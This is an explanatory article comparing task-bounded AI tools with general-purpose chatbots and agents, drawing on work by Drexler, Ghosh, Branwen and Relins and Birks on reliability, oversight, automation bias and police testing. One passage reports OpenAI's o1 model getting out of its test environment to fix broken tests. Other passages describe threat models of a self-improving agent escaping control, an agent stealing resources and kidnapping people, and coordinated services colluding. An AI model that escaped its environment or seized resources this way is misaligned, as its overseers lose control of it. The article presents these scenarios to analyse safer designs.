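# Task-bounded AI tools versus general-purpose chatbots

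## What makes an AI system narrow or general

A task-bounded AI tool does one defined job, such as scoring a mammogram for signs of cancer. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, responds to almost any typed request. Some researchers and practitioners argue that hospitals, law firms, schools and public bodies should rely on many bounded tools, each reliable at its own task and answerable to a person, rather than give staff one assistant for everything. Critics reply that general systems may do many of those jobs better, and that one system is cheaper to maintain than dozens. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "narrow" can describe the model, the product around it or the authority that people give it.

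When US computer scientists including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, they envisioned machines that could do any task previously exclusive to humans. The programs that followed were far more limited. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by inserting the user's own words into prepared questions. Researchers later adopted "artificial narrow intelligence" for systems that work in one area and "artificial general intelligence" for a hypothetical machine with abilities like a human's. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, classifies every existing system as narrow, including large language models. Others dispute this, and a category that includes both a chess program and ChatGPT doesn't help people choose between them. The EU's AI Act has a less demanding standard in *Article 3* (European Commission),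 which defines a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

### Model, product and authority

The model is the trained part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. A task-specific model is narrow because its developers trained it for one job. Deena Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) that most radiology models detect a single finding in one type of image. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks from instructions alone.

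The product is everything around the model: the inputs it accepts, the sources it searches, and the form of its answers. A legal research tool can use the same general-purpose model as a public chatbot and still be a bounded product, because it accepts only legal questions and draws its answers from a library of statutes and court decisions. An open chatbot takes requests on any subject. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) uses "chatbot" in this sense when it argues for task-specific tools. The maker of a bounded product can also state its intended purpose, meaning the use they design, test and offer it for. Much regulation depends on that statement.

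Authority is how much the system may decide or do before a person checks its work. An agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, can have a lot of authority. For example, an office agent might read a week's email, write and send replies, and move the meetings they mention.

| System | Model | Product | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram classifier | Narrow: developers trained it to score breast images | Narrow: takes a mammogram, returns a score | Usually low: a radiologist decides |
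| Legal research tool on a general-purpose model | General | Narrow: takes legal questions, answers from a legal library | Low: a lawyer decides what to use |
| Open chatbot | General | General: takes requests on any subject | Low in ordinary conversation: it returns text |
| Office agent | General | Fairly general: works across email, calendars and files | High: it can complete several steps before anyone looks |

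The columns vary independently, so studying one is not enough to determine the others. An open chatbot is general in both its model and its product, yet in an ordinary conversation the user decides what happens next. IDx-DR, a program that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, is narrow in both, but US regulators allow it to deliver a result without a physician reading the image. A narrow model can therefore have more authority than a general one.

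### How the models work

To build a mammogram classifier, developers collect past images and label each one as cancer or no cancer. For medical images, the label typically comes from a pathology result or from two or three experts who agree. The untrained model gives each image a roughly random score. A training program compares the score with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error, and repeats this over the whole collection until scores and labels largely match. The developers then run the model on a holdout set, which is data with known outcomes that they kept out of training (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*).

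Two figures usually summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The model returns a score, so someone also has to choose the cut-off above which an image counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but sends more healthy women for further tests.

A good holdout score applies only to images like those in the holdout set. Mousa reports in Works in Progress that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Mousa also reports that, among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital.

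Developers train a general-purpose language model without a specific task in mind. They take an enormous body of text, hide words in it, and adjust the model until it fills the gaps well. Researchers call this method self-supervision, because the text itself contains the answers and nobody has to label it. Further training then improves the model's performance on particular kinds of task. The user directs the finished model with a prompt, a request in ordinary language. As Rehak describes it, the model computes a likely next word, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process with the longer text until the response is complete. The same model, with the same internal numbers, can translate a contract or summarise it, depending on the prompt.

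Developers can also specialise a model by continuing to train it on text from one field, such as medicine or finance. Wang and colleagues still class such a model as general-purpose because it keeps the broad internal representation of language it started with. The word "medical" in a model's name is therefore weak evidence that the model is narrow.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to build a bounded product on a general-purpose model. The maker of a legal research tool, for example, first splits its library into short passages and indexes them. When a lawyer asks a question, search software finds the passages closest to it in wording or meaning. The product adds these to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them. The model still writes its answer word by word, but it can now draw on material that was not in its training data, and the lawyer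 has sources to check. The search may still miss the decisive case, or the model may misstate a passage it was given. Either error can produce a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as a claim that a real court decision supports a point when it does not.

### Reliability

Reliability means how often, how consistently and how predictably a system does its task correctly in the conditions where people use it. Average accuracy measures only how often it does so. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the ideas of consistency and predictability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and developed ways to measure them.

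To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and computed (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and it approaches 0 as *p* approaches one half. Suppose two systems both average 80%. One solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and always fails the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds on four runs out of five at every task, so its consistency is 0.36. Staff can learn which 20 tasks not to give the first system, but they have to check everything the second one does.

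To decline at the right moment, a system also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone is not enough. A system is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. But a system that reported 80% on every task, and was right on 80% of them, would be perfectly calibrated without showing its user which answers to doubt. A bounded product can partly rely on fixed rules to decide when to decline. IDx-DR accepts only adults with no earlier retinopathy diagnosis and needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils the image, it must withhold a result and refer the patient to a specialist.

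Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved noticeably, while consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on open-ended research and file-handling tasks. The researchers suggest that the more structured customer-service setting may make consistent behaviour easier, which would favour bounded products, but they say other differences between the tests could explain the gap. The customer-service set had only 26 tasks, and all three companies have since released newer models.

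Many of the models also did worse when the researchers merely rephrased an instruction. A product that replaces free text with a form or a button removes that source of error, whichever model it uses.

How reliable an AI system must be depends on how much authority it has to act on its own. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Severity also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) states that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that an average hides the catastrophic ones.

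### Human oversight and automation bias

Human oversight is a person's real ability to check, change, reject or stop what a system does. In its tightest form, which specialists call a human "in the loop", a person approves each output before it takes effect, as when a radiologist signs every report. In a looser form, a human "on the loop" lets the system run and steps in on exceptions, such as refunds above a set sum. In an even looser form, a person may set the goals, review overall results and keep the power to halt the system.

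Having a person approve every output is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and under a heavy workload reviewers start approving outputs without properly checking them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Reviewing overall results works for large volumes but catches harm to individuals late. Nobody can approve every action an agent takes on a long task, according to the same work, which recommends general monitoring for most of the work and individual approval above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved.

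*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that a score is easier to oversee than a written analysis because the reader only has to ask whether the score fits the wider case, whereas a written analysis replaces the thinking the reader would use to check it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must understand a system well enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. They warn that poor designs make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. The AI Act sets similar requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. These rules apply from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and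 from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing.

Article 14 also requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes errors in which people overlook problems the system failed to flag from errors in which they act on its wrong advice.

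Breast imaging studies have examined both AI that misses a cancer and AI that gives wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI suggestion missed the cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures measure how people respond to advice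 and do not predict results in a clinic.

Both studies concern a very narrow kind of output, so narrowness does not prevent automation bias. General models cause it too. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Those whose version contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse. Fluent prose may cause stronger bias than a bare score, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

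### The argument for bounded tools and the main reply

With these terms in place, the case for bounded tools runs as follows.

1. For a defined task, people can state in advance what inputs a tool will receive and what a correct output looks like.
2. Where they can state this, they can measure the tool's reliability before relying on it and set the conditions in which it must decline.
3. A tool with limited inputs, outputs and actions can fail in fewer ways, and the people who do that job every day are well placed to notice when it does.
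4. A person can fairly answer for a tool's results only if that person can check them and reject them.
5. An assistant that is open to any request meets these conditions less well, because nobody can list its uses in advance.
6. Therefore, where mistakes are costly, organisations should use many bounded tools in preference to one general assistant.

This argument doesn't require a task-specific model. Its premises concern inputs, outputs, actions and checks, which are features of the product and what it is allowed to do, so every tool could still have a general-purpose model inside it. The argument is weakest where it relies on people. Reliability measured in one hospital may not hold in another, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiments accepted bad advice even though the task was part of their own job.

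The main argument for general-purpose models is that they may do each narrow job better, and that one system is cheaper to maintain. With narrow tools, each question in radiology needs its own model, as Mousa explains in Works in Progress. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and would get a list of separate answers instead of a description of the image. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60 percent of the total but address only a minority of the scans that US radiologists read. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* (2025) estimates that licensing a single application costs roughly €10,000 to €100,000 a year, before deployment costs. At those prices, ten applications would cost a hospital between €100,000 and €1 million a year.

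A generalist medical model would in principle escape this. According to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* (2024), staff could give it a new task in plain language without retraining it. What it learned from one specialty could also improve its work in another. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (2026) lists early systems of this kind but notes that researchers have not fully characterised their performance on medical images. Replacing ten tools with one general model would also save a hospital less than the licence fees suggest, because staff would still have to check the model's accuracy on all ten tasks and repeat those checks whenever the supplier changed the model.

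## Proposals to build many limited systems instead of one assistant

Arguments for bounded tools usually concern one job in one workplace, but some researchers propose that AI as a whole should develop as a large collection of limited systems. The most detailed version of this proposal is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. More recently, Ghosh and colleagues have made a case that starts from the view that a chat window is a poor default for most uses of AI. Drexler mainly proposes limits on authority, while Ghosh and colleagues propose limits on the product. Both proposals can work with a general-purpose model underneath, although Drexler did not expect one.

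### Drexler's services

Drexler argued that nobody needs a general, self-improving AI agent. People want AI to do things like drive a car, design a spacecraft or prove a theorem, and developers can supply each of these as a service. He was responding to a worry that many AI safety researchers had in 2019 about one route to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In that scenario, developers build a general agent, which improves its own software until nobody can control it and then pursues goals of its own.

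Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His main example is language translation. The system takes in text, returns a translation, and the task ends. Training on chemistry, history and psychology can improve the translation, because texts mention all of these, but the program still only translates. Drexler concludes that a system can draw on very broad knowledge and still do a bounded job.

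Broad tasks are handled by combining services. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for instance, needs vision, route planning, speech recognition and a component that interprets what the passenger meant. Developers can build and test each one separately, then connect them. Larger jobs need more services, much as a chemical company needs separate specialists in chemistry, finance and customer relations.

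Drexler suggests matching requests to services with a method that neural networks already use. The system represents the request as a list of numbers, *q*, and each service as another list, *k*. It then computes their cosine similarity, (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|), which is close to 1 when the lists are alike and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the first number in each list stands for translation and the second for summarising. A request at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 against a pure translation service at (1, 0) and 0.96 against a service at (0.6, 0.8) that does both, so the system picks the second service. Real lists contain tens to thousands of numbers. Drexler pictures the services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, where a broad service is a large tile and a gap is a task that no service can do yet.

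Other services fill gaps in the collection by developing new services. They interpret a client's request, propose designs, build and test the new service, and upgrade it after release. Drexler argues that general intelligence amounts to this ability to develop new capabilities, so the collection as a whole would be general even if every service in it were limited.

### Why Drexler sees no need for a single agent

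No single job requires every ability, so putting all of them into one agent adds nothing for the client. Drexler thinks the same is true of AI research, which consists of separate tasks such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. AI can speed up each task, and the technology can improve very quickly, without any system rewriting itself.

A single agent would have to contain all the same functions, so it would be no simpler, and developers could no longer see those functions separately. With separate services, developers can test a component on its own, replace one that performs badly, or get plans from several independently built systems and use others to look for flaws in those plans.

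Separate development also allows a tool to stay fixed while people use it. Developers can gather experience from every copy, train a new version centrally and test it before release. *N* copies collect a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one copy would take, so a thousand cars gather in a day what one car would gather in almost three years. Keeping the tool fixed between releases supports the argument that organisations can measure a bounded tool's reliability before relying on it, since a test result only holds for the version tested.

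Drexler applies the idea to medical research, arguing that nobody would develop cancer research as one task for one system. He is responding to an example from the safety literature in which a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on, because nothing in its instructions rules this out. Modelling cells, running experiments and allocating money are different jobs, and law and institutional rules already require human oversight of the ones that affect patients. AI could take over much of the work and leave that oversight in place.

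The case for these proposals rests almost entirely on arguments from engineering practice, with little measurement. Drexler's most concrete evidence was a translation system built from thousands of small networks, with a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The networks specialised in different aspects of language during training, without anyone assigning them roles. Drexler expected broader tasks to produce more specialisation and doubted that one system could generalise across all human knowledge.

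A single large language model can now translate, summarise, write code and discuss medicine. Several of these models use the same design as that translation system, so the specialisation Drexler expected between systems happens inside one model. This removes one reason to build services from narrow models. His reasons for limiting the job, testing the parts and keeping each released version fixed still apply, whether a service uses a narrow or a general model.

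### The case against chat as the default

Ghosh and colleagues' definition of "chatbot" excludes customer-service bots and single-field assistants that preserve existing workflows and require expert knowledge. Their criticism would therefore largely not apply to a legal research tool. They also accept that conversation helps language learners and people with certain disabilities, but they object to making open chat the standard way to use AI.

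Ghosh and colleagues argue that the design of chatbots creates an illusion of authority, which weakens users' own judgement. A search engine lists sources for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot usually gives one finished answer and hides how it selected the content. Chatbots also require no training to use, and they often end an answer by offering next steps, which makes it less obvious that the user could dispute it.

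Some employers then add pressure by rewarding staff for using AI as much as possible, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing" after the tokens, or pieces of words, that language models process. As heavy use becomes normal, more money goes into chatbots and their data centres, alternatives become harder to find, and people rely on chatbots even more. The chain ends in harms to individuals, such as lost skills and fatigue from constantly checking answers, and to society, such as lost jobs, pollution and concentrated economic power.

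Ghosh and colleagues ran no experiments, and the research they cite supports some of these links much better than others. In one experiment, models from different companies all gave one of the same two metaphors when users asked for one about time. This measured result supports the claim that chatbots narrow the range of ideas people see. But Ghosh and colleagues attribute the sameness to shared training data and methods, which would also affect a bounded product built on the same models.

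Their evidence on lost skills includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. That AI highlights possible polyps on a video and involves no chat, so the study suggests that task-specific tools can erode skills too. They also cite research that found lower well-being among people who used chatbots more intensively for companionship. This is an association, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

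The environmental costs are real and include an estimated $6.7 billion in public health costs from US data centres in 2023. But data centres run much more than chatbots, and a legal tool built on a large general-purpose model needs them too.

The central claim, that chat interfaces lead to over-reliance, is supported mostly by argument. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same model, one through open chat and the other through a structured form, and comparing how often each group accepts a wrong answer. Chat can't be the only cause of over-reliance, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiments followed wrong suggestions from software that had no chat interface.

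In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues rate five classes of AI system on nine kinds of harm. Only general-purpose chatbots built on language models get the most serious rating for all nine, while task-specific AI gets it for none. They give no scoring method, so the ratings are their opinion and add no independent evidence.

They sort the harms into three layers and propose four remedies. The model layer covers faults of the language model, such as hallucination. The interface layer covers effects of the conversation, such as misplaced trust. The deployment layer covers effects of running AI on a large scale, including on jobs, energy and market power.

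| Remedy | Model layer | Interface layer | Deployment layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific tools without chat | Avoids opaque models | Avoids the harms of conversation | Reduces pressure on infrastructure |
| Modular systems with replaceable parts | Makes parts easier to audit | Makes inputs and outputs clear, but may keep a chat window | Spreads out computing and reduces dependence on one supplier |
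| Chatbots that give users more control | Improves transparency, but the model stays opaque | Offers several answers and makes them easier to challenge | Does not apply |
| Policy and institutional safeguards | Can require disclosure | Can regulate content, with little effect on the design | Directly targets labour, energy and market power |

The modular remedy resembles Drexler's services. AI would be built into existing software, take defined inputs and return outputs that the user can inspect. Ghosh and colleagues argue that people would keep their skills because they would still have to frame the problem and interpret the result. Of the policies they suggest, the most relevant to hospitals and schools is public procurement that favours transparent, task-specific systems fitted to existing workflows.

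The table rates task-specific tools too favourably at the model layer, because many of them contain a language model and can still hallucinate. Ghosh and colleagues concede that modular tools will reproduce the harms of the deployment layer if they depend on the same few suppliers of computing and the same poorly paid labour. Bounding the product therefore helps most with the interface, where the evidence of harm is least direct.

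### Tool AI and pro-worker AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes that developers instead build "Tool AI", which remains a controllable tool for human use and does not become a rival or a replacement. He counts systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic. Aguirre argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AI, and that people could probably manage it, at least in principle. Because his concern is the combination of the three properties, a general system could still count as a tool if people kept firm control over it.

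Economists have proposed a different test, based on whether AI makes workers' expertise more valuable. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend people's judgement, open up new tasks and help them learn skills faster. They argue that companies underinvest in this kind of AI, partly because of poor incentives and a widespread belief in automation. They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform and targeted investment in health care and education.

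A bounded tool doesn't necessarily pass this test. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish technologies that augment labour, augment capital, automate work, level out differences in expertise, or create new tasks, and they regard only the last as unambiguously good for workers. Software that reads scans so that a hospital can employ fewer radiologists is narrow, but it automates work. A tool that lets a nurse do part of a specialist's job helps the nurse but may make the specialist's knowledge less valuable. The economist Joshua Gans objects in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the paper never makes clear what pro-worker AI is. If he is right, the term is little help to an organisation choosing between products.

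### The objection that agents will displace tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will not stay content with tools. Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, responds to an earlier distinction by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that developers could get most of the benefits of advanced AI, with much less danger, by building only tools. Branwen replies that agents will be more useful and more intelligent.

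The argument about usefulness is that human checking limits how much AI can speed up a process. If checking takes a share *f* of the total time and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, then by Amdahl's law the whole process becomes 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*f*. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better AI can at most double the system's speed, but a competitor who removes that person can go faster.

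Branwen adds that the person may eventually stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

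On intelligence, Branwen argues that an agent can do whatever a tool does by only giving advice, so a good enough agent should match any tool and beat it wherever acting helps. Branwen also argues that AI learns better when it can act, because a program that selects its own training examples can learn more from each one. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that those games never contained.

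Acting during training may make a system more intelligent, but developers decide separately what the finished system is allowed to do. AlphaGo learned by acting, yet afterwards it could only choose moves on a board. Drexler likewise argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, can produce components for bounded services. An agent could restrict itself to advice, but a buyer can't be sure it always will, so someone who only wants advice is safer with a product that has no means of acting.

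The argument about usefulness is harder to answer, and Drexler accepts part of it. He expects competition to push people into handing fast, tactical decisions to AI, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time. A system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a person several excellent options, so Drexler sees little reason for people to give up control of strategic decisions.

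Much professional work falls between these extremes. Radiology reports don't have to be ready within a millisecond, but a hospital produces thousands of them, and the time spent checking them costs money. Branwen grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Both are common in medicine and law, which gives bounded tools better prospects there than in trading or chess.

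Branwen's objection also shows a weakness in the proposals. People check a tool less as they come to trust it. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but so many drivers follow its routes that it can change traffic across a city. If staff approve whatever a tool recommends, the tool has nearly as much influence as an agent, and the organisation may wrongly believe that a person is in control.

### When many services act as one

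A collection of limited services may still behave like one general system. Drexler's complete set of services includes one that coordinates the others and gives the client a single, seamless interface, so the whole set would look much like a general assistant to the person using it. If an office has separate services for reading email, editing calendars and making payments, each is easy to limit. But a coordinator that can use all of them might read a fraudulent invoice in an email and pay it, which no single service could do.

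Drexler replies that a group of systems need not act as a single agent with a single aim. The agents that most worried safety researchers act as if they gave every outcome a score and pursued the highest one. A standard example from voting theory shows that a group may have no such scores even if each member does. If three services rank plans A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no set of scores can describe the group's preferences. Drexler also recommends that services compete and criticise one another's proposals, which makes it harder for them to collude.

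This shows only that a collection of services can avoid acting as one agent. Drexler acknowledges that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. Testing each service separately is therefore not enough. The office in the example would also have to limit what the coordinator can combine, perhaps by requiring a person to approve any payment prompted by an incoming email.

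### The growth of agents by 2026

Branwen's prediction about what companies would build has held up well. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sold agents that could write and run code, browse the web and work with a user's files. Much like Branwen, *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion page to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, says AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. It also argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

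The prediction about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models gained most of their breadth by predicting existing text without taking actions, the kind of training Branwen expected to fall behind. Reinforcement learning then made them better at reasoning and long tasks, as Branwen would have expected. Branwen also counts the early success of text prediction as partial support, because a model that learns to predict what people write is learning to imitate agents.

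There is less evidence that agents have displaced tools. Companies that sell agents also sell products with a narrower scope, and Ghosh and colleagues give two examples. Google's NotebookLM organises work around documents the user uploads, and Anthropic's Claude Design lets the user edit a design directly on a canvas.

Some agents also fit Drexler's proposal, since he expected services to include agents with stable, bounded tasks. A coding agent that fixes one fault, runs the tests and stops for review is a service in his sense. An office agent with standing permission to act across email, files and payments is much closer to what Branwen predicted. Total sales of agents can't settle the disagreement because they include both kinds.

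## Police forces, product rules and the argument from testing

Drexler favoured separate services partly because developers can test each one. Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds centre their argument on testing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 paper on policing. They argue that building a narrow tool forces developers to do much of the work that makes it testable, whereas anyone can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt. They classify a product as narrow or general by the model it uses, so one that does a single small job still counts as general if it contains a language model.

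Police forces have strong reasons to want general-purpose models. Officers spend much of their time on paperwork, and a UK government review estimated that fully digitising public services, with AI as a central part, would save over £45 billion a year. Supporters promote the models for drafting reports, sorting incoming demand and summarising intelligence.

### From a score to a page of prose

Relins and Birks compare narrow and general-purpose AI on four properties that existing safety frameworks ask for: accuracy, freedom from bias, explainability and accountability.

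To build a face matcher, developers have to decide what counts as a correct match and collect pairs of photographs labelled "same person" or "different people". They can keep some labelled pairs out of training and use them to measure how often the finished tool matches strangers and how often it misses a true match. A summary of a witness statement has no such label. Two good summaries may not share any sentences, and a bad one may contain only true statements but leave out that the witness was unsure of the suspect's height. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who tested general-purpose models on programming tasks because software can check code automatically. Much of the code that passed the checks was still unfit for use.

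Testers can measure a face matcher's bias by calculating its error rate for each ethnic group. If the rates differ, developers can add photographs of the group with more errors or give its examples more weight in training. A model's prose can treat groups differently without containing a countable error, for example by calling one man "aggressive" and another "distressed" for the same behaviour. Finding such patterns means reading a great many reports closely, and the findings apply only to the version of the model that wrote them. Relins and Birks also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models that passed standard bias tests still associated race with criminality and weapons in indirect tests.

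To explain a risk score, a tester can change one input, such as the person's age, and record how far the score moves. A language model asked to explain its assessment writes more text, which may have little to do with what produced the assessment. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed this by giving models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. The experiment supports Relins and Birks's doubts about a model's own explanations. But Turpin and colleagues detected the pattern's influence by changing the input and comparing the outputs, as a tester would with a risk score. That method therefore also works on a language model when the answer is a choice from a short list.

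Accountability is simpler with a bounded output because it is clear where the machine's contribution ends. A matcher returns a similarity score, and an officer decides whether it justifies further investigation. A written analysis already contains judgements that the officer would otherwise make, such as which evidence matters and what it suggests. Relins and Birks add that fluent prose can persuade a reader whether or not it is accurate. They rely on Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who ran experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people and found that techniques for making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Those experiments were about political persuasion, and the effect may not apply to a model that nobody has tuned to persuade, such as one summarising a burglary report.

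The last part of their argument concerns the number of uses to be audited. A narrow tool needs labelled data, specialists and money, so a force acquires only a few, and auditors have a chance of keeping up. A force could put a general-purpose model to hundreds of uses before anyone has examined one. Relins and Birks argue that restricting scrutiny to "high-stakes" uses doesn't solve this, because the stakes depend on where an output ends up. A routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor reads it to decide whether a child is in danger.

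### Whether checking means redoing the work

Most guidance on police AI relies on a person reviewing the output. Relins and Birks think this review works for a score but not for a written analysis. Suppose a model reduces 200 pages of messages to one page for an intelligence analyst. To know that the page leaves out nothing important, the analyst has to read all 200 pages, so the model saves little time. An analyst who doesn't read them can't really vouch for the summary. Relins and Birks conclude that a force cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight.

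This argument holds for omissions but is much weaker for what the output contains. If the product links each sentence to the message it came from, the analyst can check that sentence in seconds. A model that finds one threat among 50,000 messages on a seized phone may save days of reading, and the officer needs to read only that message to confirm it. The officer still won't know whether the model missed a second threat.

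The time saved therefore depends on the job. If a report takes 60 minutes to write and an AI draft takes 20 to check, and one draft in ten fails the check and needs rewriting, the average time is 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 minutes. If a proper check takes 55 minutes, the average rises to 61 and the tool saves no time. A force can measure these times before it buys anything.

Narrow outputs are not always easier to check, either. An officer who sees a suspect rated as a high risk for reoffending cannot check whether the rating is right, because the outcome is months or years away. The officer can only look for relevant facts that the tool didn't have and otherwise trust earlier tests of the score.

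### What 3,000 correct answers prove

Suppose a force tests a tool on 3,000 representative cases and finds no errors. The true error rate might still be above zero, because a tool that fails rarely can get through a test by luck. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest plausible rate by setting this chance to 5%:

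(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 cases, the limit is 3/3,000, so the force can say with 95% confidence that the tool fails on less than about 0.1% of cases. A single error in the test would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

A test that finds no errors doesn't rule out harm. A force that processes 200,000 reports a year could still have up to 200 errors. The limit also applies only to the average error rate across all cases. If 2% of them involved an interpreter, the test included only 60 such cases, and the limit for those is 3/60, or 5%. Lowering that limit would require testing more interpreted interviews.

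The calculation holds only if later cases resemble the tested ones, and with an open-ended assistant they may not. If the 3,000 cases were all summaries of witness statements, but officers later use the assistant for something else in one request out of ten, the test gives no information about those other requests. In the worst case all of them fail, and the overall error rate could be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10%, which is a hundred times the guaranteed limit even though the model hasn't changed.

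Testing each use separately would restore it, but fifty uses would need 150,000 cases, and the force would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier replaced the model. The force could instead draw its 3,000 cases at random from everything officers ask. That would give a valid average for this year's mix of requests, but a use that made up one request in a thousand would contribute only about three cases. The average would also stop being valid once officers found new uses for the assistant.

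The argument from testing depends on someone being able to mark each answer right or wrong. Two clerks will nearly always agree on whether a number plate was copied correctly from a statement, but experienced officers may disagree about an assessment of whether a family needs a visit. If they do, the force cannot count errors until it decides what an acceptable assessment must contain.

### The record of narrow police tools

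Narrow tools do not have a good record in policing, as Relins and Birks acknowledge, though they should have one if they are so much easier to test. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing sex is a different task from matching faces, but in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found a similar problem in face matchers. Many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some showed little or no gap.

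How a police force uses a face matcher can matter as much as the matcher's error rate. If a matcher wrongly pairs two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search through 500,000 photographs will produce about five false candidates. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed after software matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. The software only matched faces, and officers were supposed to treat the match as a lead.

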